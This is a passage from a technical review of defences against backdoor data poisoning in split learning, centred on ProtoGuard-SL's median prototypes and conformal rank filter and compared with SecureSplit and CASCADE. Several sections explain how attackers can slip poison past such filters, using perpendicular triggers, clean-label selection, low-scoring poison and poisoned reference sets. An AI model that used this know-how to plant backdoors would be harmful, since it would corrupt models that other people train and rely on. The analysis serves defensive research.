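| 0.5 | 0.894 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.29 | 0.77 |

Halving a small trigger cuts its score to a quarter if the trigger is perpendicular, but only to half if it points at another class.

When there are many dimensions and few classes, most directions are perpendicular to the embedding and to all the prototypes. In a space of *d* dimensions, the *C* prototypes and the embedding together span at most *C* + 1 dimensions, which leaves at least *d* − *C* − 1. A ResNet-18, a common image network, has 512 numbers in its last layer before the output, so with ten classes at least 501 of the 512 dimensions are perpendicular. The share is smaller with more classes. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 numbers in that layer, and the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, leave about half of the dimensions. Bank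 Marketing, a dataset in the tests of Shui and colleagues, has only two classes, so its consistency vector has two entries.

How much this helps an attacker depends on the layer. At the last layer before the output, neural collapse aligns the weights with the class means. A trigger perpendicular to all the means would hardly change the prediction there, so an effective trigger has to move the embedding in a direction that the score detects. In split learning, however, the server's remaining layers can learn to respond to almost any direction, including one unrelated to the prototypes.

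Research on unfamiliar inputs suggests that the neglected directions contain useful information. *ViM* (2022) reports that the part of a representation that has no effect on the class scores still helps to detect images unlike the training data. In *CORE*, Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) removed the part of each representation parallel to the weights of the predicted class. For familiar images, what remained tended to point in a direction typical of the class. This tendency was weaker for unfamiliar images, with an average cosine difference of 0.05 to 0.09 in three convolutional networks and about 0.3 in two transformers. This remainder still includes the other classes' directions, so it overlaps with what the consistency vector measures. Neither paper tested poisoned data, but a defender could add a second score, which ProtoGuard-SL lacks, for the part of each embedding outside the span of the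 prototypes.

### How far can poison move the median?

ProtoGuard-SL uses medians for both the prototypes and the reference patterns. Shui and colleagues say the median is robust to "a small fraction" of poisoned embeddings in a class. Looking at a single coordinate shows how small that fraction must be.

Let *F*(*x*) be the share of clean values at or below *x*, and let π be the class poison share. In the worst case, all the poisoned values lie on one side, say above every clean one. The median *M* has half of all values below it, and these are all clean, so

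(1 − π)*F*(*M*) = 0.5, and therefore *F*(*M*) = 0.5/(1 − π).

The median thus moves to a higher percentile of the clean values. *Best Arm Identification for Contaminated Bandits* (Altschuler, Brunel and Malek, 2018) proves that no other arrangement of the contamination can move it farther. Contamination can move the mean without limit. The next table gives the shifts in standard deviations of the clean values, assuming these are normally distributed.

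| Class poison share π | Clean percentile at the median | Shift of the median | Shift of the mean, poison 1 s.d. away | Shift of the mean, poison 10 s.d. away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56th | 0.14 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 63rd | 0.32 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 71st | 0.57 | 0.3 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 83rd | 0.97 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 100th | no limit | 0.5 | 5 |

The median works much better than the mean against extreme poison, but slightly worse when the poison is only one standard deviation away. A careful attacker is likely to prefer small, consistent changes, so the median is less useful than it is reputed to be.

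The formula also assumes that the clean examples left in the class are a random sample, but a clean-label attacker can choose which examples to alter. If the attacker alters the examples with the lowest values so that they have the highest, the new median is the 0.5 + π quantile of the original class, which is the 60th percentile for π = 0.1 and the 80th for π = 0.3. Altschuler and colleagues analyse this stronger adversary separately and find that it makes estimation harder by at most about a factor of two.

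The scores change abruptly once poison makes up more than half of a class. Suppose class 1 has five examples, three at the clean position (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and two at the suspect position (0.6, 0.6, 0.1). The prototype and the reference pattern both come from the clean examples. The clean examples therefore score 0, and the poisoned ones score 0.63. If one more clean example moves to the suspect position, the poisoned examples score 0 and the clean ones score 0.63, so a filter would remove the clean data first.

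Shui and colleagues may come close to this point in their tests. They set the poison rate to 5 percent but don't say of what, and 5 percent of the whole CIFAR-10 training set would be half of the target class.

Small shifts also add up across coordinates. If poison moves each of 512 coordinates by 0.14 standard deviations, the prototype moves by 0.14 × √512, or about 3.2. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, explains that an error proportional to √*d* is unavoidable for both the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Both can withstand contamination of up to half the data without breaking down completely (*On the breakdown point of transport-based quantiles*, 2024), but their errors can still be large below that level. Tukey's median, a point chosen to be central from every direction,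 avoids the growth with dimension but is impractical to compute in more than a few dimensions. Since 2016 there have been fast algorithms whose error from contamination also doesn't grow with dimension, but ProtoGuard-SL doesn't use them.

The coordinate-wise median has an advantage in split learning that these general results do not cover. If the server concatenates the embeddings of four clients and one client is malicious, the attacker directly controls only a quarter of the coordinates. The medians of the remaining coordinates do not change, and the shift in the example falls to about 1.6. This works because the method treats each coordinate separately, but for the same reason its result depends on the choice of axes. For example, the points (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) have the coordinate-wise median (0, 0), but rotating them by 45 degrees, taking the median and rotating back gives (0.5,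 0.5). *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) shows that methods unaffected by rotation perform poorly when bad entries are scattered over different coordinates of different examples, and that the coordinate-wise median does not have this weakness.

### Mean or median in practice

Dey and Islam ran one of the few direct tests of how much the choice of centre matters. Their attack changes 1,500 labels in CIFAR-10. In one version nearly all of these become "cat", so about 23 percent of the cat class is mislabelled. They compared ordinary mean prototypes with a trimmed version, which drops the 20 percent of each class farthest from a first estimate of the centre and then recomputes the mean. They used AUPRC to measure how well each method ranked poisoned examples above clean ones. It is 1 if every poisoned example ranks above every clean one and about 0.03 here for a random order.

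| Attack and prototype | AUPRC, features from the poisoned model | AUPRC, features from a frozen network | Attack success after removal and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks as deer, mean | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.4% |
| Trucks as deer, trimmed mean | 0.27 | 0.98 | 0.2% |
| Dogs as cats, mean | 0.04 | 0.67 | 23.0% |
| Dogs as cats, trimmed mean | 0.04 | 0.73 | 25.7% |

The last column is for the frozen network. Trimming improved the ranking a little but did not reliably produce a safer model. Changing the source of the features made far more difference, as one would expect if training on false labels pulls the mislabelled images towards their new class. Dey and Islam did not test the coordinate-wise median, but their results suggest that a defender should worry about the representations before the exact choice of prototype. In split learning, the server can't change the source of the features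 because it has no images to put through another network.

Dou and colleagues also use a coordinate-wise median, but they compute only one for all classes. Their defence first compresses the embeddings, expands them again to exaggerate small differences, and then keeps those within a set radius of the median. Without that transformation, distance from a single centre would be a poor test for poisoning. If the three classes in the worked example are equally large and lie at their prototypes, the overall median is (0, 0, 0). The suspect is 0.85 from this point and the typical clean embedding is 0.91 from it, so the suspect would look more normal than the clean embedding.

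### Cosine or covariance-scaled distance

A deviation that is normal in one direction may be very unusual in another. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account by scaling each direction by how much the data vary along it. For a representation *h*, a class mean μ_c and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share, the squared distance is

(*h* − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ_c).

If clean examples have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 0.5 contributes 0.25 in the first and 25 in the second. The distance covers every direction, including those perpendicular to the prototypes, so it could detect a trigger that hardly changes any cosine.

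In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) studied this distance as a way to detect unfamiliar images. They found that in many networks it depended heavily on the length of the representation, so long vectors looked unfamiliar and short ones familiar, whatever the image showed. Scaling all vectors to length 1 before computing the distance improved the results in 41 of 44 networks. At a threshold that accepted 95 percent of familiar images, the average share of unfamiliar images also accepted fell from 42.5 to 34.9 percent. The scaled version also outperformed cosine similarity wherever they compared the two. These results support ignoring length, as ProtoGuard-SL does, but they also suggest that cosine similarity alone discards useful information.

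The comparison may not carry over to poisoned data, because Müller and Hein estimated the covariance from clean examples. Poison inflates the variance in the direction in which it deviates. Suppose poison makes up a share π of a class and lies at a single point, a distance *D* from the clean mean. For large *D*, the variance in that direction is close to π(1 − π)*D*², and the poison lies (1 − π)*D* from the mean of the whole class. Its distance therefore approaches √((1 − π)/π) standard deviations. With π = 0.1 the poison is never more than 3 standard deviations away, however large *D* is, and with π = 0.3 the limit is about 1.5.

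*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves a related result for SPECTRE, a detector that rescales representations by their covariance. With an ordinary covariance estimate, filtering can fail to lower the share of poison at all, so SPECTRE needs an estimate that resists outliers. Such an estimate is demanding in high dimensions because with 512 coordinates, a covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, compared with 512 numbers for a prototype. Scaling the consistency vectors instead would be a compromise with far fewer values to estimate. With ten classes, their covariance matrix has only 55 distinct entries, and scaling would stop the naturally variable similarities from dominating the score. The covariance estimate would still need protection from poison, and scaling could not recover information that the cosines have already lost.

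### One prototype or several

A single prototype works well if the examples of a class form one group. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025), which uses prototypes to judge whether a model's answer is reliable, makes each prototype by averaging 16 images of a class, because a mean is stable and a few odd images hardly affect it. The paper acknowledges that one mean represents a class poorly if its images form distinct subgroups. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes a general shift towards several prototypes per class for this reason.

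Subgroups are a problem for the median. If 60 percent of the aeroplane pictures show planes in the sky and 40 percent show planes on the ground, and the two groups differ clearly in some coordinate, that coordinate's median lies among the values for planes in the sky. The planes on the ground then deviate by nearly the whole gap between the groups, just as poison would. There may also be no sensible centre. Many networks set a feature to zero when it is absent, so a feature present in fewer than half of a class's images has a median of 0. If every feature were like this, the prototype would be the zero vector, and its cosine with any other vector would be undefined.

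The usual remedy is to split each class into clusters and give each cluster its own prototype. This would keep the planes on the ground from being flagged, but it could also hide the poisoned examples. If they form a compact group, a clustering algorithm may well give them their own prototype, which they would match almost perfectly. A defender would then need another way to tell a legitimate subgroup from a poisoned one, such as a few examples known to be clean.

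## How does a rank-based filter decide what to remove?

A deviation score has no natural cut-off. In the earlier example, a clean embedding scored about 0.16 with ten classes and 0.5 with a hundred, so a threshold that suits one dataset may fail on another. ProtoGuard-SL therefore ranks the scores within each class and removes the highest-scoring examples. The ranking comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives error rates from ranks. But ProtoGuard-SL ranks each example within a set that already contains it, so it removes nearly the same share of every class, whether or not the class is poisoned.

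### The ordinary conformal p-value

Suppose a bank wants to know whether a new transaction is suspicious, and it has *n* past transactions that it knows to be legitimate. It gives each transaction a score, with higher scores for stranger ones. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, give the conformal p-value of a new transaction with score *s* as

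p = (number of reference scores at least as large as *s* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

The bank flags the transaction if p is at most α. If only one of nine reference transactions scores as high as the new one, p is 2/10, or 0.2.

If the new transaction is legitimate, it is one of ten legitimate transactions, and its score is equally likely to have any rank from highest to lowest. Without ties, p is therefore equally likely to be 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the chance that p is 0.2 or less is exactly 0.2. In general, the chance of flagging a legitimate transaction is at most α. The "+ 1" counts the new transaction itself. Without it, p would be 0 whenever the new score was higher than all nine others. This happens to one legitimate transaction in ten, and the bank would flag it however small α was.

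This argument holds for any distribution of scores, as long as the data are exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines data as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same when they are reordered. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition. By contrast, a rule that flags scores more than two standard deviations above the mean would flag 2.3 percent of clean items if the scores followed a bell curve, but 5 percent if they followed an exponential distribution.

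However, ranks discard the size of the scores. A score slightly above all nine reference scores and a score a thousand times larger both get a p-value of 0.1. The p-value also can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), so a filter with α = 0.01 needs at least 99 reference items before it can flag anything.

Exchangeability can fail even when the reference data are clean. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to an image three times and measures how much the network's output probabilities change. A trigger tends to keep the prediction stable, so here a low score is suspicious. With 100 clean images and α = 0.05, the threshold is the sixth-lowest clean score. If exchangeability held, a new clean image would score at or below this threshold about 6 percent of the time (6/101). On versions of CIFAR-10 with different class balances, the false positive rate ranged from 5.9 to 29.6 percent.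 One possible reason is that the network had trained on the suspect images but not on the clean reference images, which may have made its predictions for the suspect images more stable even without a trigger.

The choice of reference set also determines which kind of error α limits. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) look for poison in collections of captioned images. They take the pairs whose captions fit the images worst as a reference set of likely poison, then rank doubtful captions by their distance from the captions in this set. A low p-value means that a caption does not resemble the poison, so they keep the pair. In this reversed test, α limits the share of poison that the filter misses, provided that the remaining poison is exchangeable with the obvious poison in the reference set.

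### Ranking within each class

Some classes are naturally more varied than others. Suppose a compact class has 1,000 clean scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a diffuse class has 1,000 spread evenly between 0 and 3. If a filter pools the scores and removes the top 10 percent, all 200 removed examples come from the diffuse class. If it ranks each class separately, it removes 100 from each.

The same effect occurs in real data. *libconform v0.1.0* (Fassbender, 2019) describes a test on 9,298 images of handwritten digits, in which a conformal method with pooled ranking had an overall error rate of about 5 percent, as intended. But the rate was 11.7 percent for the digit 5 and below 1 percent for 0. An error meant that the correct label got a p-value of 0.05 or less, so a filter based on these p-values would have removed 11.7 percent of the correctly labelled 5s. *A tutorial on conformal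 prediction* (2007) reports that ranking within each label kept the error rate for 5s close to 5 percent. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) proves more generally that such ranking keeps the error rate within each category at or below α if the examples are exchangeable.

Shui and colleagues rank within classes to make their filter robust to differences in scale and class size. When they removed the class-specific part of the method, attacks succeeded more often.

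Ranking images within each class can lead a filter to discard many clean images, because a backdoor attack usually concentrates its poison in a single class. Suppose an attacker alters 500 images in one class of CIFAR-10, which is 1 percent of the training set but 10 percent of that class. If every poisoned image scored higher than every clean one, a filter that ranks all the images together could remove all the poison by discarding the top 1 percent. A filter that ranks within classes would have to discard about 10 percent of every class, including about 4,500 clean images from the nine classes without poison.

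### ProtoGuard-SL's filter

For an example with deviation score s_k in a class of *n* examples, ProtoGuard-SL computes

p_k = (number of scores in the class at least as large as s_k + 1)/(*n* + 1)

and removes the example if p_k is at most α. The default α is 0.5.

This looks like the ordinary formula, but the class already contains the example. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and consider the *r*-th. If there are no ties, exactly *r* scores are at least as large, including the example's own. Its p-value is therefore (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 1), and the filter removes it exactly when

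*r* ≤ α(*n* + 1) − 1.

The p-values in a class always form the same list, 2/(*n* + 1), 3/(*n* + 1) and so on up to 1, and the scores only determine which example gets which value. How many examples the filter removes therefore depends only on the class size and α.

| Class size *n* | Removals at α = 0.05 | Removals at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 249 | 2,499 |
| 500 | 24 | 249 |
| 20 | 0 | 9 |

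The first row is a full CIFAR-10 class. Shui and colleagues use batches of 5,000, so the second row is roughly what a class would contain if the server ranked each training batch separately. In both cases, the default setting removes about half of every class.

The formula counts each example twice, once among the class scores and once in the "+ 1", but this barely changes the result. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when an item already belongs to the ranked set, the valid p-value is *r*/*n*, which would remove 2,500 examples instead of 2,499. Ties matter more, because tied examples all get the highest p-value any of them could have had. If 300 poisoned embeddings in a class of 5,000 shared the same top score, each would have a p-value of 301/5,001, or about 0.06, and a filter with α = 0.05 would keep them all. Exact ties should be rare, though, when embeddings consist of many real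 numbers.

Ranking examples within their own set is a valid way to test whether one of them, chosen in advance, is unusual. It is weak as a filter because the number of examples it removes doesn't depend on how many are poisoned. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) distinguish the older problem of finding outliers within a single dataset from their own, which uses a separate clean dataset as the reference. The next table compares the two approaches for a class of 5,000 examples, assuming that the separate reference set is large and clean and that every poisoned example scores higher than all clean ones.

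| Contents of the class | α | Removals, separate clean reference | Removals, ranking within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poison | 0.05 | about 250 | 249 |
| 500 poisoned examples | 0.05 | about 725 | 249 |
| No poison | 0.5 | about 2,500 | 2,499 |
| 500 poisoned examples | 0.5 | about 2,750 | 2,499 |

With a separate reference and α = 0.05, the filter removes all 500 poisoned examples and about 5 percent of the 4,500 clean ones. The defender would also see from the unusually high number of removals that something was wrong with the class. ProtoGuard-SL removes 249 examples in both cases, so the defender would get no such warning.

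Bashari and colleagues considered a similar method, Naive-Trim, for cleaning a contaminated reference set. It removes the *m* highest-scoring items, where *m* is a guess at the number of outliers. They found it unsatisfactory because it can also remove clean items with high scores, which makes the remaining data look more uniform than clean data are. When no scores are tied, ProtoGuard-SL's filter is equivalent to applying Naive-Trim to each class with *m* equal to α(*n* + 1) − 1 rounded down. A training set doesn't have to match the clean distribution as closely as a reference set does, but a model may still learn less about unusual members of a class if the filter keeps discarding them.

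### The best case

Suppose every poisoned example in a class has a higher deviation score than every clean one. The filter removes about α*n* examples, and at most π*n* of them can be poisoned.

If α is at least π, the filter removes all the poison and makes up the rest of its quota with clean examples. That takes (α − π)*n* of the (1 − π)*n* clean examples, so the false positive rate is about

(α − π)/(1 − π).

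If α is below π, the filter removes no clean examples, but it can remove at most α/π of the poison.

| Class poison share π | α | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | no poison to find | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 100% | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 17% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 100% | 29% |

A better score can't improve on these numbers. The filter would need α = π to remove all the poison and nothing else, but the defender doesn't know π, which also differs between classes. In the CIFAR-10 example with 500 altered images, the default setting removes 24,990 images from the ten classes, and 24,490 of them (98 percent) are clean even with a perfect ranking.

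The fixed quota also links the two detection rates when the ranking is imperfect. The poisoned and clean examples that the filter removes must add up to the quota, so

π × (true positive rate) + (1 − π) × (false positive rate) ≈ α.

With π = 0.1 and α = 0.5, the false positive rate is 44 percent if the filter catches all the poison and 56 percent if it catches none, so the rate is a poor guide to the quality of the score. Even random scores would remove about half the poison at this setting. The WaNet results on traffic signs suggest that this can be enough to stop an attack that uses little more poison than it needs, so a low attack success rate at α = 0.5 is only weak evidence that the deviation score works.

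### A threshold that adapts to the data

SecureSplit, the defence by Dou and colleagues, lets the number of removals vary. In each round of training, the server takes six steps:

1. It compresses each embedding to two numbers with UMAP, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together.
2. It expands the result to the original length with a polynomial transformation, which can enlarge small differences. For example, 2 and 3 differ by 1, but their squares differ by 5.
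3. It takes the coordinate-wise median of all the expanded embeddings, whatever their class.
4. It finds *R*, the smallest radius around this median that contains at least half of the embeddings.
5. It computes the variance *V* of the expanded embeddings and multiplies *R* by the factor *f* = 1 + 1/(*b* + *V*), where *b* is a setting with a default of 1.5.
6. It keeps the embeddings within the enlarged radius and removes the rest.

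Without the fifth step, the filter would always discard about half the data, much like ProtoGuard-SL at its default setting. Dou and colleagues reason that poison increases the variance, so a low variance suggests clean data and justifies a larger radius. With the default *b*, the factor is always between 1 and 1.67, so the filter never removes more than half of the embeddings and always removes those farther than 1.67*R* from the median.

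How much clean data this removes depends on how the embeddings are distributed. Suppose, for example, that they form a round bell curve in two dimensions with variance *V* in each direction. The share farther than a distance ρ from the centre is then exp(−ρ²/2*V*). That share is one half at ρ = *R*, so the share beyond *fR* is 2 to the power −*f*².

| Variance *V* | Factor *f* | Share of clean data removed |
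|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.40 | 26% |
| 10 | 1.09 | 44% |
| 100 | 1.01 | 49% |

If poison raised *V* from 1 to 3 and left *R* unchanged, the factor would fall from 1.40 to 1.22. The tighter radius might exclude more poison, but it would also exclude about 36 percent of the clean data, up from 26 percent.

The four rows of the table describe the same clean data in different units. Multiplying every coordinate by 10 raises *V* from 1 to 100 and nearly doubles the number of removals, although nothing else about the data has changed. Ranks don't have this problem, because multiplying every score by 10 leaves their order unchanged. SecureSplit could avoid the problem by using *V*/*R*² instead of *V*, because this ratio doesn't depend on the units. Poison would still tend to raise the ratio, because a few distant points increase the variance much more than they increase the radius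 that contains half the data.

The two rules also treat an unpoisoned class differently. ProtoGuard-SL removes about half of it at the default setting, however closely its examples agree. SecureSplit has no quota for each class, so it may remove nothing from a class near the overall median and most of a class far from it. In the worst case, it could discard five of ten equally large classes completely. This can't have happened throughout training in the main CIFAR-10 comparison by Dou and colleagues. SecureSplit's accuracy there was at least 83 percent, and a model trained on only five of the classes could not have exceeded 50 percent.

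## What error guarantee survives when the reference data are poisoned?

Shui and colleagues call their filter "distribution-free". In conformal statistics, this term normally goes with a theorem that limits false alarms whatever distribution the scores follow. The theorem requires clean reference data, which a defender with only a suspect training set doesn't have. Poison in the reference data often leaves the limit on false alarms intact, but it lets more poison through.

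### The theorem for clean reference data

Suppose a defender has *n* clean reference items and tests a new item that, if clean, is exchangeable with them. The standard theorem, which Bashari and colleagues take from a book by Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, is that for a clean new item

P(p ≤ α) ≤ α.

If scores can't tie, the false alarm rate is also at least α − 1/(*n* + 1), so it is almost exactly α when the reference set is large.

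The proof is the rank argument from the bank example. A clean new item is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks. With *n* = 1,000 and α = 0.02, the detector flags items in the top 20 ranks, so it flags a clean item with probability 20/1,001, or just under 2 percent.

The theorem does not limit how much poison the defender misses. It would hold even if the scores were random numbers, and the defender would then flag 2 percent of the clean items and 2 percent of the poisoned ones. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) points out that nobody can prove a detection rate without some assumption about the poisoned data.

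The limit also holds only on average over the reference sets the defender might have collected. Bates and colleagues warn that an unlucky set can keep the false alarm rate above α for as long as the defender uses it. With 1,000 reference scores and α = 0.02, the rate varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so it usually lies between 1.1 and 2.9 percent.

A defender can ask for a limit that holds for nearly every reference set, but this is expensive. Xian and colleagues place the threshold so that the share of clean reference scores below it is

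1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2*n*)).

The false alarm rate is then at most α for all but a share δ of reference sets. With *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.043. A defender who wants a rate of at most 5 percent must therefore set the threshold so that only 0.7 percent of the reference scores exceed it. For α = 0.02, the formula would require more than 100 percent of the reference scores to fall at or below the threshold, so the method uses the highest clean score as the threshold instead.

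The new items also share one reference set, which makes their p-values correlated. This correlation can mislead a defender who checks whether a class contains any poison using Fisher's combination test, a common way to merge many p-values into one. Bates and colleagues show that, in large samples with three new items for every reference item, a Fisher test meant to raise a false alarm for 5 percent of clean batches raises one for 20.5 percent. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure still limits the share of clean items among those flagged, on average.

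### Ranking suspect data against themselves

If a class contains no poison, the theorem holds even when a filter ranks the class against itself. ProtoGuard-SL uses medians, which don't depend on the order of the examples, so every clean example has the same chance of getting each rank. But this result is trivial because the filter removes a fixed share of every class anyway.

Poison undermines the theorem in three ways. The reference scores no longer come only from clean data, the shifted medians can change the scores of clean examples, and the examples that a clean-label attacker leaves alone may not be a random sample of the class. Shui and colleagues don't state a limit on false alarms, with or without poison. The only guarantee they mention concerns leaks of private information, and they don't specify its assumptions.

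### How contamination changes the false alarm rate

Bashari and colleagues worked out what happens when a reference set contains some outliers, which for a backdoor defender are the poisoned items. They assume that the score function comes from separate data. Let *n*₀ be the number of clean reference items and *n*₁ the number of poisoned ones, so that *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁. Let *Q* be the threshold that a new score must exceed to get a flag, which is the reference score in position (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up, counting from the lowest. Finally, let *F*₁(*Q*) be the share of poisoned reference scores at or below this threshold. Their Lemma 2.2 is that, for a clean new item,

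P(p ≤ α) ≤ α − (*n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − E[*F*₁(*Q*)]),

where E is the average over possible reference sets. The factor *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1) is roughly the ratio of poisoned to clean items. The last bracket is the share of poisoned scores above the threshold minus α. If it is positive, contamination lowers the limit on false alarms.

The proof again counts places in the ranking. A clean new item is equally likely to take any of the *n*₀ + 1 places that belong to clean items. At most α(*n* + 1) places lie above the threshold, and every poisoned item there fills a place that a clean item could have had. The probability of a false alarm is therefore at most

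(α(*n* + 1) − number of poisoned scores above the threshold)/(*n*₀ + 1),

and averaging this over reference sets gives the lemma.

If E[*F*₁(*Q*)] < 1 − α, contamination makes the test conservative, meaning that it flags fewer clean items than α allows. This condition is weak because, at α = 0.02, it requires only that more than 2 percent of the poisoned scores lie above the threshold on average, and random scores would achieve about that. Bashari and colleagues expect the condition to hold if the detector is fairly accurate and the outliers are not adversarial. Contamination made the test conservative on all nine of their datasets.

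But a backdoor attacker who knows about the defence will try to give poisoned items low scores. If all of them fall below the threshold, *F*₁(*Q*) is 1 and the condition fails. The limit then becomes α(*n* + 1)/(*n*₀ + 1), or about α divided by the clean share of the reference set. With α = 0.02, it rises to 2.1 percent if 5 percent of the reference items are poisoned, and to 4 percent if half of them are. Low-scoring poison therefore can't cause many extra false alarms unless there is a lot of it, but the attacker still benefits because the defender misses the poison.

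*Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026) reaches a similar result for particle physics. High-scoring contamination in the reference data makes every p-value at least as large as it would be with clean data, so it reduces sensitivity but preserves the limit on false alarms. The paper calls this failing safe, but notes that the limit can break if the contamination also enters the data used to train the score. That happens when a defender computes prototypes from suspect examples. Even when the limit holds, a conservative test misses more poison, which is usually a greater danger to a backdoor defender than false alarms are, whereas the serious error in physics is to announce a particle that doesn't exist.

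### An example with 50 poisoned scores

Suppose a reference set has 1,000 scores and the 50 highest are poisoned. With α = 0.02, the threshold is the 981st score from the bottom. Of the 50 poisoned scores, 31 are at or below it, so *F*₁(*Q*) = 0.62. The lemma limits false alarms to

0.02 − (50/951) × (0.98 − 0.62) ≈ 0.001,

or about 0.1 percent.

Now suppose a new poisoned item comes from the same distribution as the other 50 and, like them, scores higher than every clean item. It is equally likely to have any rank among the 51 poisoned items. The defender flags it only if it ranks in the top 20, so the chance of catching it is 20/51, or 39 percent. If the reference contained only the 950 clean scores, the defender would catch every such item, at a false alarm rate of 2 percent.

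A higher α helps:

| α | Limit on false alarms | New poisoned items caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 20% |
| 0.02 | 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 98% |
| 0.06 | 1.1% | 100% |
| 0.10 | 5.3% | 100% |

When α is below the poisoned share of the reference set, nearly all the reference scores above the threshold come from poisoned samples. Defenders who knew this share could set α slightly above it, but they normally don't know it.

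### Trimming the reference set

Discarding the highest reference scores to remove poison, as Naive-Trim does, raises the false alarm rate if those scores are clean. In the example, discarding the top 50 would remove exactly the poison. But if all 1,000 scores had been clean, a new item would be flagged if it ranked in the top 19 among the remaining 950. Any of the top 69 ranks in the original set would be enough, so the false alarm rate would be 69/1,001, or 6.9 percent instead of 2 percent.

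*Safe Urban Traffic Control via Uncertainty-Aware Conformal Prediction and World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a general limit on false alarms when the reference data are poisoned. If the defender trims a share τ of the scores and at most a share τ′ of the reference set is contaminated, the false alarm rate is at most α + τ + τ′. With τ at the paper's setting of 2 percent and τ′ also at 2 percent, a test with α at 1 percent could have a false alarm rate of up to 5 percent.

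Bashari and colleagues propose Label-Trim, which adds human inspection:

1. Score all the reference items.
2. Have a person inspect the *m* items with the highest scores.
3. Remove those that are outliers and keep those that are clean.
4. Compute p-values from the remaining items as usual.

If *m* is at most α(*n* + 1), the limit on false alarms has the same form as in Lemma 2.2, plus 1/(*n*₀ + 1). In the example with α = 0.02, this permits 20 inspections, which would raise the share of poison caught from 39 to 76 percent. Inspecting the 50 highest scores would raise it to 100 percent.

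They tested the method with CIFAR-10 photographs as the clean data and images from six other collections as outliers. The representations came from a network trained on other data, and the person could inspect 50 images. The table gives averages over the six collections for α = 0.01. Detection is given relative to detection with the untrimmed, contaminated reference set.

| Reference set | False alarms, 1% contaminated | Relative detection, 1% contaminated | False alarms, 5% contaminated | Relative detection, 5% contaminated |
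|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated, no trimming | 0.8% | 1.00 | 0.4% | 1.00 |
| Highest scores removed without inspection | 1.7% | 1.66 | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Label-Trim | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.17 | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Label-Trim came close to the result for a perfectly clean reference set. Trimming without inspection exceeded the 1 percent limit on false alarms, even though the experiment gave it the true number of outliers. But it detected four times as many outliers at 5 percent contamination, so someone cleaning a training set might well accept its false alarm rate of 3.6 percent, though they could no longer claim the 1 percent limit.

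The person could instead have inspected 50 randomly chosen images and used the clean ones as a small reference set. This detected nothing, because the lowest possible p-value with 50 reference items is 1/51, which is above 0.01.

Backdoor poison is harder to find by inspection than images from another collection, because a correctly labelled aeroplane with a faint trigger may look normal. In split learning, a person would have to inspect embeddings, which is hardly possible.

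### A reference set of likely poison

CASCADE, Chen and colleagues' filter for captioned images, uses examples that are likely poisoned as its reference set, so the theorem bounds missed poison instead of false alarms.

Its first stage looks for captions that don't fit their images. A pretrained network predicts each caption's representation from its image. CASCADE computes the image's cosine similarity to this prediction and to the actual caption, takes the difference, and fits a mixture of three bell curves to the differences. A pair counts as clean if it belongs to the lowest curve with a probability above 0.8. CASCADE uses the 100 pairs with the largest differences as the poisoned reference set and classes the remaining pairs as doubtful.

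The second stage uses only the captions. Attackers typically write poisoned captions from templates that mention the target class, so they resemble each other. CASCADE scores each doubtful caption by its average cosine distance from the 100 reference captions, and each reference caption by its average distance from the other 99. It keeps a pair if the resulting p-value is at most ε. If a poisoned pair is exchangeable with the reference pairs, the probability of keeping it is at most ε.

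Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this condition is idealised, because the 100 worst-fitting pairs aren't a random sample of the poison. They support it by reporting that between 92 and 98 percent of the reference pairs were poisoned, depending on the attack. This doesn't establish exchangeability, because a reference set could contain only poison and still represent only its most obvious examples. A better argument is that CASCADE selects the reference pairs by how badly image and caption fit, but ranks the doubtful pairs by caption alone. If one set of templates produced all the poisoned captions, the obvious and the subtle poison should have similar captions.

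Clean pairs in this reference set tend to have high scores because their captions are unlike the poisoned ones. By the same reasoning as in Lemma 2.2, these clean pairs raise the p-values of doubtful pairs. CASCADE then removes more clean pairs but misses fewer poisoned ones. For a backdoor defender, removing a clean pair is usually a better error than missing a poisoned one.

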